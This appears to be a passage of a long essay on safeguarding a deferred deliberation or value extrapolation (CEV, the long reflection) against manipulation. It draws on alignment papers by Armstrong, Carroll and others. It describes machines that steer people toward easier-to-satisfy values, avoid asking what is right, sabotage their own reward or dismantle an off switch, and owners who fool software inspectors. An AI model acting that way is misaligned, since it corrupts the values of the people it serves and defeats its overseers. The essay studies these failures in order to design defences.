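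Showing the earlier copy the effects of a change also exposes it to influence. If the present Pia is charming and persuasive, her account of her new life may win the copy over. Custodians could instead give the copy a written description of the method and the resulting behaviour, and not let it talk to the present Pia.

A human's earlier state can't be saved and woken later. Ines could instead write a sealed statement at the start, listing the methods she would refuse. Officials could later compare it with what advisers had done to her. The statement would leave out any method she had not imagined.

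An earlier self cannot help if a change can no longer be undone when someone reviews it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, particularly changes that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. A charter could forbid value-altering drugs, implants and edits unless someone has shown that their effects can be undone. It could also require a trial reversal after a fixed time, whether or not the changed person still wants one. These rules could not cover arguments, because nobody can return Ines to the state she was in before she heard one.

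## Protecting the record from which values are extrapolated

If Ines takes part in a deliberation herself, she may notice that an adviser is pushing her and stop talking to it. In a value extrapolation, a machine works out her answer from a record of her mind. Someone could alter that record without her knowledge, or alter Ines before the machine makes the record.

### What the machine reads

Besides a brain readout, Yudkowsky mentions an approximate model of each person's mind as a possible input. The machine could build such a model from behaviour, such as what people buy and whom they help, or from testimony, such as interview answers. People can lie in an interview or act for show if they know somebody is recording them. A brain scan is harder to fake, but ordinary people can't check its accuracy, so they would have to trust whoever ran the scanner.

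A detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person, created only for the machine to consult. Yudkowsky worries that avoiding such models could introduce systematic errors, because the machine would have to use cruder ones. Whoever decided how to simplify the models could then favour one side.

The machine also needs a definition of "knowing more". Yudkowsky imagines giving someone new knowledge, letting them think for a year, and seeing what they believe after growing up for fifty more years. He jokes that a program labeled "volition-extrapolating" could replace a person with a potted plant and decode the waving of its leaves. Programmers could cheat more subtly by counting their own religion as knowledge. Yudkowsky says that if they wrote their own standards of wisdom and kindness into the machine's search for leaders, they would be taking over the world by proxy. He would instead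 start from each person's present idea of wisdom, ask what idea they would adopt if they knew more, and repeat the question for that wiser self.

Outsiders, programmers and the machine itself could each corrupt all of these inputs:

| Input | Outsiders | Programmers | The machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Swap or delete stored files | Set the scanner to misread some groups | Change people before the scan |
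| Behaviour | Add invented actions | Decide which actions count | Offer choices that produce the behaviour it needs |
| Testimony | Bribe or threaten people | Write loaded questions | Pick whom to ask, and when |
| Meaning of "knowing more" | Plant false facts | Treat their own doctrine as knowledge | Adopt the reading that is easiest to satisfy |

Ordinary security methods can protect stored files. Custodians in several countries could each keep a copy and publish a short code computed from it, which would no longer match if anyone changed the file. But a matching code shows only that the file hasn't changed since they computed the code, not whether it was accurate then or whether somebody had already tampered with the person it describes.

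### Values altered before the scan

Suppose Otto can't break into the archive, so he tries to change people before the machine records them. If he spreads a rumour that a neighbouring country poisoned the wells, extrapolation may undo the damage. The machine corrects the false belief, and any hostility that rested on it disappears.

Teaching people to hate their neighbours regardless of the facts is more dangerous. Even then, people may wish they were less hateful, and the machine would take that wish into account, as it does for Fred, who hates Steve but hopes to outgrow his hatred.

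A drug or neural edit could remove that hope too. If it made Fred proud of his hatred, the extrapolation would start from a man who wanted to hate more effectively. Yudkowsky writes that the process has to start from the present self, so it can't correct a change to the judgement that guides it. The most thorough tampering is therefore the least likely to be corrected. If people would otherwise split 55 to 45, Otto could reverse the majority by altering slightly more than one person in twenty, all from the larger side.

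### Early and repeated snapshots

An early snapshot of everyone's values gives Otto less time to manipulate them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a machine that takes its goal from an envelope. The machine can't change a goal that somebody wrote an hour ago, but if somebody will write the goal an hour from now, the machine can write its own first.

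Choosing a date for the snapshot is harder than choosing one for closing the roll. A past date stops Otto completely, but nobody scanned brains then, so the machine would have only old letters, surveys and purchase records. An announced future date allows good scans but gives him time to prepare. One compromise is to scan people in random order at short notice and keep older evidence for comparison.

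An early snapshot of a person's values can also preserve a bad state of mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whom a machine can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Before he changes, Bob never wants to see this material, and afterwards he always does. A machine that follows a record of his original preferences doesn't show it to him. But if the record was made when he was already a conspiracy theorist, the machine keeps him one, and converts him again if he recovers.

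Acting on an early record of people's values can even lead them to reject those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would dislike the life once he had it. A machine that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even if he became miserable. A machine that extrapolated his values might avoid this by predicting his regret, but it would then need a rule for whether the ambition or the regret had more authority.

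Several dated snapshots make sudden tampering easier to catch. Suppose five yearly records put Ines's support for settling other star systems at 30, 32, 31, 80 and 82 out of 100. The latest record is 82, the average is 51 and the median is 32. If the median were used, Otto would have to corrupt three of the five records, but the result would not reflect Ines's new view if she had reached it honestly.

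The snapshots are therefore more useful for flagging suspicious changes than as a formula. If most people's views in one town shifted 50 points in a year while views in nearby towns hardly changed, officials should find out why. Slow changes might still escape notice, as would the edits to Pia, the digital mind whose owner shifted her views by a point a year.

### Every value has a cause

Once officials have found what caused a change in people's values, they must decide whether to discount the new value. They can't discount every value that somebody deliberately instilled, because parents and schools instil a large part of what people care about. They also can't keep only the values that have no outside cause, because every value has one.

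Carroll and colleagues show that the pattern of approval and disapproval may not be enough to identify manipulation either. Suppose the machine makes Bob take violin lessons, which he hates at first and later treasures, instead of feeding him conspiracy theories. The scores could be identical, but many people would call the lessons education and the conspiracy theories manipulation. Officials need a standard for judging methods that doesn't come from the record, such as whether people approved the method before anyone used it on them.

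A narrow rule would be easiest to apply. It could discount only physical changes, such as drugs and neural edits, that the person didn't agree to in advance. Such a rule would let much indoctrination through, but a broader one would tempt each faction to accuse its opponents of being brainwashed.

If officials discount a value because it came from manipulation, they should use the last reliable record of the person's values rather than drop the person from the count. Otherwise someone could silence opponents by drugging them. People born into an indoctrinating society may have no record from before the indoctrination, and officials would then have to accept their values as they are or invent others for them.

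### When the machine prefers one answer

The machine itself may have a reason to tamper. Suppose its designers tell it to find out whether people hold value A or value B, then satisfy whichever they hold. It expects a score of 4 if the answer is A and 10 if the answer is B, because B is easier to satisfy. If each answer is equally likely, its expected score is

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.

If loaded questions would raise the chance of B to 90%, the expected score becomes

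0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4.

The machine gains 2.4 by steering people towards B, even though it serves their original values no better than before. A design that rewards it for satisfying whatever people end up saying is enough to create this incentive, even without malice.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) calls this motivated value selection and shows that it can also stop a machine from asking people what is right. In his example, a machine can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it considers cake and death equally likely to be what morality requires. It predicts that if it asks, people will say cake, so it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided, causes three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore chooses not to ask, which Armstrong compares to plausible deniability.

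He lists subtler methods, such as questioning people when they are tired, using ambiguous words, and choosing examples that lead to the desired general rule. More extreme methods include bribing respondents or taking over the communication channel and supplying the answers itself.

A machine may even accept a penalty to get the answer it prefers. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child choosing a career will adopt whatever goal a parent names. The mother will say banker, which scores 10, and the father will say doctor, which scores 1. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her and scores 9, although the penalty makes that choice worse under both goals.

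They also ran a version of this as a computer simulation. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program avoided them and pursued the banker's money. It calculated its score as 4.9 points, but its score under the correct goal was −0.1.

Armstrong's proposed condition resembles a rule for honest reasoning about evidence. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to make you more confident, you should already be more confident today. Similarly, no action by the machine should change how likely it expects to find any value correct. For every value *u*, action *a* and fact *h*, the condition is

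E[P(*u* is correct | *h*, *a*)] = P(*u* is correct | *h*).

The machine can still learn, because the answer may move its confidence from 50% to 0% or 100%, but it can't choose an action that makes either result more likely.

The condition includes the fact *h* because some statements mix values with facts. Suppose the machine must choose between making cakes and causing deaths. It can produce three of one but only one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. Its expected score is 1.5. If someone tells it that the right value is whichever is harder to satisfy, cake and death remain equally likely, but its expected score falls to 1. Without *h* in the condition, the machine would still have a reason to avoid receiving this information. Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build a machine that meets the full condition.

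A result can also be rigged while the averages stay steady. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a program that will play White or Black in a chess game, depending on a coin toss, and is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. A reward for a White win and a reward for a Black win remain equally likely, but the program will reverse them because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Similarly, a machine that swapped the labels "go" and "wait" on everyone's records could leave the odds unchanged while reversing what each result means.

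They therefore prefer a stronger property they call uninfluenceability. It requires the correct goal to depend only on facts about the world that the machine can discover but can't change.

### Removing the gain

Armstrong's other solution adjusts the machine's score whenever its goal changes. If it switches from goal *u* to goal *v*, its new score is

*v* − E(*v* | it switches) + E(*u* | it doesn't switch).

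In the example with A and B, a machine that now pursues A expects a score of 4 if it continues and 10 if it switches to B. After the switch, its score is B − 10 + 4, which it expects to equal 4, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. The −10 and +4 then stay fixed, so the machine still tries to do well at B. If it achieves 12 instead of 10, its score rises from 4 to 6.

The formula requires an estimate of what would happen without the switch. Armstrong sends the instruction to switch through a device that has a tiny chance of permanently blocking it. The machine compares worlds where the instruction arrives with the rare ones where it doesn't.

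The adjustment removes the machine's incentive to rig the answer, but gives it no reason to protect the people or equipment that supply the answer. Armstrong says a machine indifferent to its off switch might dismantle the switch for raw materials. An indifferent machine might erase the archive of brain scans to free computers for its current task, and it would have no reason to stop Otto from corrupting the scans. It might also build other machines that lack the adjustment.

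Before the switch, the machine would also sacrifice any amount of its future goal for a trivial gain in its present one. In the example, it would destroy everything needed for B if doing so gained it a hundredth of a point of A. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of the design. His formula can't determine which instructions the machine should accept as legitimate, or whether it will end up with good values.

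*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) tests related methods on an imaginary robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to adults at the door, then earns points at the bar for serving drinks to anyone wearing one. To earn more points, it gives everyone a wristband, including teenagers.

One solution is to reward the robot according to whether each customer *would have had* a wristband if it had checked everybody's identity card. Another is to award points for serving drinks based only on the 1% of customers whose cards a human also checks. Both work because the robot can't change customers' ages. In a value extrapolation, human interviewers could likewise question a random sample of people, but if the machine had already changed those people's minds, the interviewers would only confirm the changed values. A record made before the machine had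 any influence would be the closest equivalent to an identity card.

If no such record exists, the machine could estimate what people would have valued if nobody had switched it on. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to following the goal that somebody *would have written* in the envelope without the machine. The machine can still write its own note, but the note would not be evidence of that goal.

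This protects the record from the machine but not from Otto, who would still have spread his propaganda if nobody had switched the machine on. The world without the machine may also go badly. Arbital suggests that after a thousand years everyone might have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their brains. A drafter should therefore limit the estimate to the short period between switching on the machine and sealing the record.

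### Learning from people who can change

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a designer could give a machine when the people it serves may change. In their example, the machine can show Bob conspiracy theories, and the first showing converts him. If each showing is scored by Bob's opinion at the time, the first scores −100 and each later one scores +100. The machine's total is back to zero after the second showing and reaches +100 after the third, so it will convert Bob if it plans at least that far ahead.

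The table gives the effect of six of the goals on Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracies:

| Whose opinion the machine follows | What it does to Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it plans far enough ahead |
| Bob at the end | Converts him |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he would have been without the machine | Leaves him alone |
| One version of Bob that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice |
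| Every version of Bob, acting only if none of them would prefer inaction | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues put CEV in the fifth group, because it treats one idealised version of people as the authority. That may be the right choice, but somebody has to define the ideal before the machine can follow it. The last goal is the safest, but it may stop the machine from doing anything useful.

Limiting how far ahead the machine plans would stop some manipulation but encourage other kinds. A recommendation system that looks just one step ahead may show clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that none of the eight goals avoids both harmful influence and excessive caution. Their examples are very simple, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they would.

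A value extrapolation can escape much of this trade-off, because the machine doesn't have to help anyone while it makes the record. Drafters could leave the record to a system that only reads, and forbid the system that will act on the result from contacting people until custodians have sealed the record. By then, though, people may have talked for years to other AI systems, owned by companies that may care about the result.

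A sealed process also makes mistakes harder to repair. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if humans can modify the learning process while it runs, the machine will almost certainly be able to rig it. To prevent this, designers have to get a great deal right in advance, and people who know they may have made mistakes will want to see the answer before the machine acts on it.

### Looking at the answer

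Arbital illustrates the danger by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built a CEV machine. If they look at its answer, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and overrule it. If they refuse on principle to look, an undetected programming error may turn their world into paperclips. The answer might also contain material that could take control of a reader's mind.

Yudkowsky would let the programmers refuse to run the machine, but not adjust it until it gives the answer they want: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." One way to enforce this is to show the predicted outcome to a single person, the Last Judge, who can answer only "proceed" or "stop". Yudkowsky would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded. If the judge says "stop", the programmers don't learn what was wrong, so they can't use the verdict to shape the next answer in detail.

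Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 possible results would be disasters, and that the judge rejects 90% of the disasters and 30% of the sound results, because good futures may also look shocking. The judge would approve 670 results, of which five would be disasters, so the risk of disaster would fall from 5% to about 0.7%. The judge would also reject 285 sound results, or 86% of all rejections. Using the judge still seems worthwhile if stopping leaves people no worse off than before and they can try again.

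Trying again gives the programmers some control over the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow at least three attempts, which he says amounts to about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, but he would be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen. Suppose that one plausible design in ten gives an outcome the programmers secretly favour. Three attempts would give them a 27% chance of finding at least one such design, and sixteen would give them an 81% chance. According to Arbital, if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

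People would also have reason to bribe or threaten the judge. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that no other information can reach the programmers. This would discourage frivolous vetoes, but also give a frightened judge a strong reason to approve a disaster. It would be better to isolate the judge for a long time after a veto, and to draw the judge by lot from a group the programmers didn't choose.

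### The contributors' vote and the fallback

In Arbital's three-stage scheme, the project's contributors may accept or reject the result for all of humanity, but no living person sees it. The machine predicts what the contributors would think of it on reflection, and ignores any wish to reject an acceptable result because they would prefer the fallback. If they valued humanity's result at 6 and expected the fallback to be worth 9, they would still have to accept humanity's result unless it was too horrible to allow.

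Arbital suggests weighting contributors' votes by what they achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or how much they did relative to what they could have done. If donations count in proportion to their size, a donor who provides 51% of a project's support could control the vote. A faction that expected to lose the worldwide extrapolation could then buy a veto.

If the contributors reject the first result, the fallback leaves out the parts of people's minds that would disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power. Arbital argues that anyone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others can't complain when the contributors do the same to them. Arbital defends the final option, a shutdown, on the principle that others may not use the contributors' own power against them.

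The argument works against someone who openly believes that power justifies anything, but the test is about what people *would do* with power. Ines might sincerely believe that ignoring others was wrong and still give in to temptation if nobody could stop her. She could then object to her exclusion without contradicting herself. A fair test would separate the values she endorses from the weaknesses she would like to overcome, as extrapolation is already supposed to do.

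The test also depends on who counts as "others". If the word means only humans, the 90% majority that would allow cruelty to artificial people could pass, because its members respect one another's rights. The fallback then wouldn't help the victims. If the word includes artificial people, the test may exclude most of humanity's views on the question in dispute, and the remaining 10% might decide it alone.

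Yudkowsky argued against this kind of repair in his original essay. He considered that most people might still be selfish after extrapolation, but thought it dangerous to build in a correction because the programmers might rule out something wiser than they understood. He wrote that if they were going to adjust CEV to make it come out "right", they might as well abandon it.

The fallback is more defensible than an improvised correction because everyone can read the rule before the machine produces a result. The contributors can't choose which people to exclude, and the rule applies to their own minds too. The scheme has three possible endings, so it gives them no more than the 1.6 bits of influence that three attempts would. But that figure doesn't measure how different the outcomes are, and here the choice could transfer power from 90% of humanity to 10%.

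The fallback changes whose views count after a small group has rejected the result. If anyone else did this, it would count as tampering by the deliberation's own standards. It may still be better than letting a majority torture artificial people. But a published ban on cruelty to any sentient being would protect the same victims without excluding anyone's views on other questions. With that ban in place, the contributors could give up the fallback and keep only the off switch.

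## Enforcing, changing and repairing the rules

A rule protects people only if someone can discover a breach and act on it. Many breaches, such as Vera's secret copying or the editing of Pia, would happen on private computers.

### Inspectors that forget

A government that could search every private computer could enforce a ban on manufactured minds, but it could also read everyone's private messages. Bostrom and Shulman propose a software inspector, with public code, that is meant to let the government enforce the ban without gaining that access. The owner would run a copy of it on the machine, and it would look only for a short list of crimes, such as making an illegal mind or mistreating a captive one. After reporting, it would erase its memory of the inspection.

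The method fails if the inspector doesn't see the real machine. An owner might show it a convincing imitation with nothing illegal on it, run different code from the published version, or keep a second computer the authorities don't know about. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Inspectors would therefore need hardware that owners can't tamper with, and the authorities would have to track chips and electricity as well as software.

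Even an accurate inspector would accuse many innocent people. Suppose one computer in 1,000 hides an illegal mind and the inspector is wrong 1% of the time. Among a million computers, it would flag 990 guilty owners and 9,990 innocent ones. Inspecting the flagged computers again would leave about 980 guilty owners and 100 innocent ones, but only if the second inspector's errors were unrelated to the first's. Another copy of the same program would probably repeat the same mistakes.

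Forgetting also destroys the evidence, so an owner who denies the charge cannot question the inspector about what it found. The inspector could leave an encrypted record on the owner's machine, and a court could open the record only if the owner appealed.

### Treaty bots

Somebody must also act on what inspectors find, but rival factions may not trust one another's police. Bostrom and Shulman propose *treaty bots*, AIs built to enforce an agreement. Treaty bots could apply terms too complex or subjective for an ordinary contract, such as a ban on advisers that hide relevant facts. Many of these tasks would need an AI at least as capable as a human.

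Two factions that distrust each other could build the bot together and make it transparent to both. This fails if one faction hides a subtle flaw that the other can't detect. Alternatively, the less skilled faction could design the bot and the more skilled one could inspect it. The designers would then be unlikely to hide a flaw that the inspectors couldn't find, but they might not be able to build a capable enough bot.

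Almost everyone in a worldwide deliberation would be less skilled than a leading AI company. They could ask the company's competitors to check its work. If each of ten teams had an independent 50% chance of finding a hidden flaw, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But the competitors might share an interest in leaving a flaw that favoured AI companies.

*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of a paper by MacAskill, describes how such enforcement could last indefinitely. The founders would align an AI with a constitution, give it the power to enforce it, and store copies of the AI in several places. As later versions learn and change, someone would reload the original to check that their goals still match its own. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution and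 treating their views as decisive.

Reloading the original would catch the kind of slow drift that Pia's owner used, but it would also make the founders' blind spots permanent; Madison, for example, owned slaves. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the same technology could enforce minority rights or tyranny. To prevent a coup, they want several parties to jointly supervise any AI police or army.

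A time limit on the bot's power is only a partial safeguard. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which those who hold entrenched power for a short period use it to extend that period. The bot should therefore stop unless outside custodians renew its authority, and it should have no control over who the custodians are.

### Whether a long reflection needs a world government

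Ord guesses that humanity could become safe with only enough binding international rules to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. In Overcoming Bias' *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a long reflection would need much more. Preventing nuclear war means stopping a few exceptional acts, but irreversible change also comes from many small, correlated choices, which within a few decades can transform a society so deeply that the change would be extremely hard to undo. Hanson thinks only something deserving the name "world government" could prevent such change for centuries.

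Hanson also fears that such a regime would never end. People would grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. He objects to suppressing change rather than dissent, but a government able to stop everyone from changing their way of life could probably silence its critics too.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that someone would have a selfish reason to break the rules early. Suppose a group values its share of the future at 10 if everyone waits and at 30 if it settles the galaxy first. It gets nothing if a rival goes first or the authorities stop it. If it trusts its rivals to wait, the authorities can deter it by stopping more than two in three attempts. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will go first, waiting is worth only 5, and the authorities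 must stop more than five in six. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could enforce the rules.

In the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant replies that the rules need only forbid changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another answers that reversibility depends on the resources available, so with enough of them perhaps only extinction is irreversible. But nobody could recall a probe already travelling at almost the speed of light, so extinction is not the only irreversible change. The rules could forbid a short list of such acts, which would need much less policing than a ban on all lasting change.

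The kind of act banned matters as much to enforcement as the length of the list. A participant in the same discussion thinks a ban on extending life beyond 120 years could not last for millennia, because too many people would want the treatment. They think it would be more feasible to delay technologies that are expensive and offer individuals no clear benefit. By that test, a ban on launching starships is fairly enforceable, but a ban on copying minds is not. This is another reason to deny new copies a vote instead of banning copying.

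Other defenders say the alternatives are worse, since without a pause AI might destroy humanity, or economic competition might gradually change human values. Critics respond that the long reflection is supposed to begin only after humanity has dealt with such dangers, so averting them can't be counted among its benefits. They add that staying in one solar system could leave everyone exposed to the same local disaster.

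Another defence of a long reflection is that it would take up little of the future. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would use up only 0.001% of that time, so even a tiny improvement in the outcome would justify it. But if the enforcers had a 1% chance of becoming permanent tyrants and ruining the future, the reflection would have to raise the odds of a good outcome by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. On these figures, the expected loss from tyranny is about 1,000 times the loss from delay.

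Enforcement could also damage the reflection itself. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that if the reflection stopped economic growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and would use moral arguments as weapons. It also criticises MacAskill's suggestion that, to prevent conquest, international rules might stop any country from becoming too populous. People might rush to move to a country before it reached its limit, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a limit on births without atrocities.

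The charter could address Hanson's fear of a permanent regime by eventually lowering the majority needed to end it. For the first 1,000 years, lifting the ban on settling other stars might take two-thirds of the votes. After that, it might take a simple majority plus the margin for false entries. A small group could then delay lifting the ban but not prevent it. This wouldn't help if most people had come to prefer the static world because they had never known another.

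### Procedures that can rewrite themselves

The same problem affects the rest of the charter. Permanent rules preserve their authors' mistakes, but a faction that gains control of the amendment process can remove any rule that can be amended.

Yudkowsky thinks a procedure should not start with any irreversible steps already taken. He would leave out even attractive extra rules, because these are often easier to add than to remove. The first version only has to work well enough to find out what procedure people would prefer. Programmers could test and adjust it for years, and it could make straightforward improvements to itself before rewriting itself completely. It could also shut down in an orderly way if people's extrapolated wishes were against the whole scheme.

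This corrects honest mistakes better than it corrects tampering. If Otto has corrupted the records, a machine that rewrites itself based on them may make his changes permanent. Yudkowsky also accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standards. The founders would still influence the result, even without permanent rules.

### How constitutions protect themselves

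Living people have to amend their rules by voting, and constitutions offer several models. Amending Germany's Basic Law requires two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Article 79(3) bars some amendments even if the vote is unanimous, including those that would affect human dignity, the basic principles of democracy or the division of the country into states. But under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. The conclusion of a deliberation can similarly abolish a procedural floor.

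Unamendable clauses can protect terrible practices. Until 1808, Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Such clauses also depend on whoever interprets them. The constitution of Honduras limited presidents to a single term and barred amendments to that limit, but in 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the limit aside, and the president won a second term in 2017.

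A supermajority requirement offers little protection if a faction can intimidate the voters. In March 1933, the German parliament let Hitler's government make laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was 444 to 94, well over the necessary two-thirds, but the police had arrested Communist members or driven them into hiding, and Nazi paramilitaries filled the building.

Sweden delays constitutional amendments by requiring its parliament to pass them twice in the same form, with a general election in between, so voters can replace the members before the second vote. In the United States, three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment that Congress has proposed. Requiring separate bodies to agree guards against the capture of a single institution, but only if the same faction can't choose the members of all of them.

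A charter for deferred deliberation should make very few rules unamendable while the process runs. The best candidates are those that let people undo mistakes, such as the closed roll, the secret ballot and the right to argue for change. Without them, a temporary majority could make itself permanent, though even these rules might favour some values over others.

### Two votes ten years apart

Suppose the charter allows changes to the voting roll if two-thirds of the members vote for the same text twice, ten years apart. Vera proposes giving every new mind a vote. Of the 1,000 members, 400 support her, so she is 267 short of the 667 votes she needs.

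**A single campaign of persuasion fails.** If Vera's AI advisers win over 300 opponents just before the first vote, the amendment passes that vote with 700. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's gains faded to about 15% within months. If Vera's faded as much, about 45 converts would remain ten years later, and she would lose the second vote with 445. An amendment driven by a brief panic after a disaster would probably fail for the same reason. But if Vera can afford a second campaign, the rule only makes her wait and pay twice.

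**Copies fail only if the roll stays closed for both votes.** If the copies could vote, Vera would need 800 of them to reach two-thirds (1,200 of 1,800 votes). That is almost four times the 201 she needs for a simple majority, but making them takes only two more rounds of doubling. The copies would still be there ten years later, so the delay helps only if officials use it to find them.

**Threats and corrupt counting become harder.** Otto would have to keep his victims afraid for ten years or threaten them again. If each count has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.25%. But if the same office runs both counts, that chance could stay close to 5%.

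**The voting rules only delay a side that keeps growing faster.** If new members can join and Vera's side grows 0.1% a year faster than the other, it will reach two-thirds in about 1,100 years. The second vote adds ten years.

**Repeated attempts also succeed eventually.** Suppose Vera makes the same proposal every year, and each time it has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that it passes in a given year and again ten years later is only one in 400, but the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 years is about 90%. If the charter allowed only one attempt every 25 years, that chance would fall to about 10%. A drafter should therefore limit repeated attempts as well as require a delay.

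Vera could also first propose abolishing the second vote. The amendment rule must therefore apply to changes to itself, or she could use one slow amendment to make all later ones quick. Voting rules also wouldn't stop her from launching a starship without permission.

The delay also slows honest repairs. If a flaw in the roll leaves out a million refugees, they must wait at least ten years for an amendment, and 334 opponents can block it in either vote. Courts should therefore be able to correct the roll when officials have misapplied the existing rules.

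### Signs of a breach

Officials should look for breaches at random, not only when someone complains, because the victims of successful manipulation don't know that they have anything to complain about. Most signs also have innocent explanations:

| Breach | Possible sign | Innocent explanation | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-stuffing | Inspectors can't find people on the roll | The people have moved | Remove confirmed false entries and recount |
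| Manipulation | Groups reach different conclusions depending on their adviser | One adviser has better arguments | Present the missing case and vote again |
| Coercion | Many people argue for one side and secretly vote for the other | They are embarrassed by their views | Protect the victims and vote again |
| Tampering | A file no longer matches its published code | A disk has failed | Restore a sound copy and repeat the steps that used the file |

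Officials should cancel votes only when the entries are false. Cancelling the vote of someone Otto had manipulated or threatened would punish the victim and reward Otto.

### When to rerun a vote or halt

Some false votes may be impossible to trace. If a proposal wins by 600 votes to 400 and officials know that at most 150 of the votes are false, it still wins by 450 to 400 even if all 150 supported it. If as many as 250 could be false, the outcome is in doubt and officials should hold the vote again.

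Austria's Constitutional Court applied a similar test after the presidential election of 2016. The winner led by 30,863 votes, but officials had broken the counting rules in districts with 77,926 postal votes. The court found no proof that anyone had altered the result but ordered a new vote because someone could have. The same candidate won again by a larger margin. Officials can sometimes repeat only part of a vote. After problems in Berlin during Germany's 2021 federal election, people voted again in 455 of the city's 2,256 voting districts.

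A rerun also gives the losers another chance. If they have a 30% chance of winning each time, three reruns give them a 66% chance of winning at least once. The charter should therefore set in advance how serious a breach must be to justify a rerun and how many reruns it allows. Officials should also finish checking the vote before anyone sees the result, so that nobody knows which side an accusation would help.

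Halting the whole process makes sense only when continuing could cause irreversible damage. One example is an attempt to launch starships while officials are still investigating the vote that approved them. If investigators have found false entries but nothing irreversible is about to happen, the debate can continue while they work.

Neither the investigators nor anyone who would gain power from a halt should decide what happens next. A panel drawn by lot from the roll could decide instead, and would be hard to bribe in advance. Bostrom and Shulman think AIs that all sides trusted could settle factual disputes about treaties, which often lack clear standards for what counts as a breach. Such an AI could determine who had edited a file, but it would have more trouble ruling on manipulation, because people disagree about which kinds of influence are fair.

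### False accusations

People who oppose ever leaving the Solar System could also get their way by keeping the process suspended. If any serious accusation stops the deliberation for 90 days, four a year will stop it for 360 days. An accusation should therefore delay only the irreversible step it concerns. A second delay over the same decision should require new evidence and a larger majority of the panel.

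Otto can also fake evidence against his opponents. He might hide illegal copies on a rival's computer, or add 100 false voters who support the other side and then report them. If officials penalised the side that seemed to benefit, his fraud would help his own side. If they only remove the false entries, he gains no advantage in the count, though he may still damage his opponents' reputation.

Punishing every accuser who turns out to be wrong would deter honest witnesses, especially people like Ines, who may have no proof of a threat. Penalties should apply only to accusers who knowingly lied or planted evidence. The panel should also publish its reasons, leaving out details that could identify victims, so that participants can judge whether repeated investigations are protecting the deliberation or preventing it from ever reaching a decision.

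## Whether such rules can be neutral between values

Every protection in a charter rests on a judgement its drafters made before the deliberation began. They decided, for example, that Vera may try to persuade her neighbours but would be cheating if she copied herself to win a vote. If she loses because of that rule, she can object that the drafters wrote their own values into a process meant to leave values open.

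### Why a vote cannot supply its own standard

Baum argues that the drafters can't take their standard for telling good influence from bad from society. Such a standard helps determine what society's combined values are, so nobody can find out what those values are without already using one. He adds that Mahendra Prasad, who has written on social choice and AI, calls the general difficulty the "democratic imposition problem". The designers of a collective decision must impose some values on it, yet they want its procedure to be legitimate.

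Suppose 100 people must decide whether emotional preaching is a fair way to change minds. Forty-five think it is and 40 think it isn't. The other 15 thought it unfair until a preacher won them over. If the rules treat preaching as fair, their new view counts, and the vote is 60 to 40 in favour. If the rules treat it as unfair, officials restore their old view, and the vote is 55 to 45 against. Each standard wins the vote held under it, so the drafters can't use a vote to choose between them.

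Sometimes neither standard wins. Suppose instead that the 15 approved of preaching until a sermon turned them against it. Counting their new view makes the vote 55 to 45 against preaching. That result requires officials to restore their old view, which makes the vote 60 to 40 in favour.

The circularity doesn't matter when the disputed converts are too few to change the result. If 60 of the 100 had opposed preaching all along, a majority would oppose it whether or not the converts were counted. But even that result assumes that these are the right 100 people and that a majority should decide, and the vote can't establish either assumption.

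Drafters might still defend a vote by claiming that crowds find better answers than individuals do. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this claim needs a standard for "better". If the standard is the crowd's own opinion, the claim is only that the crowd does well in its own opinion. If the standard comes from somewhere else, the drafters are relying on a fixed moral view, which they chose a vote to avoid imposing.

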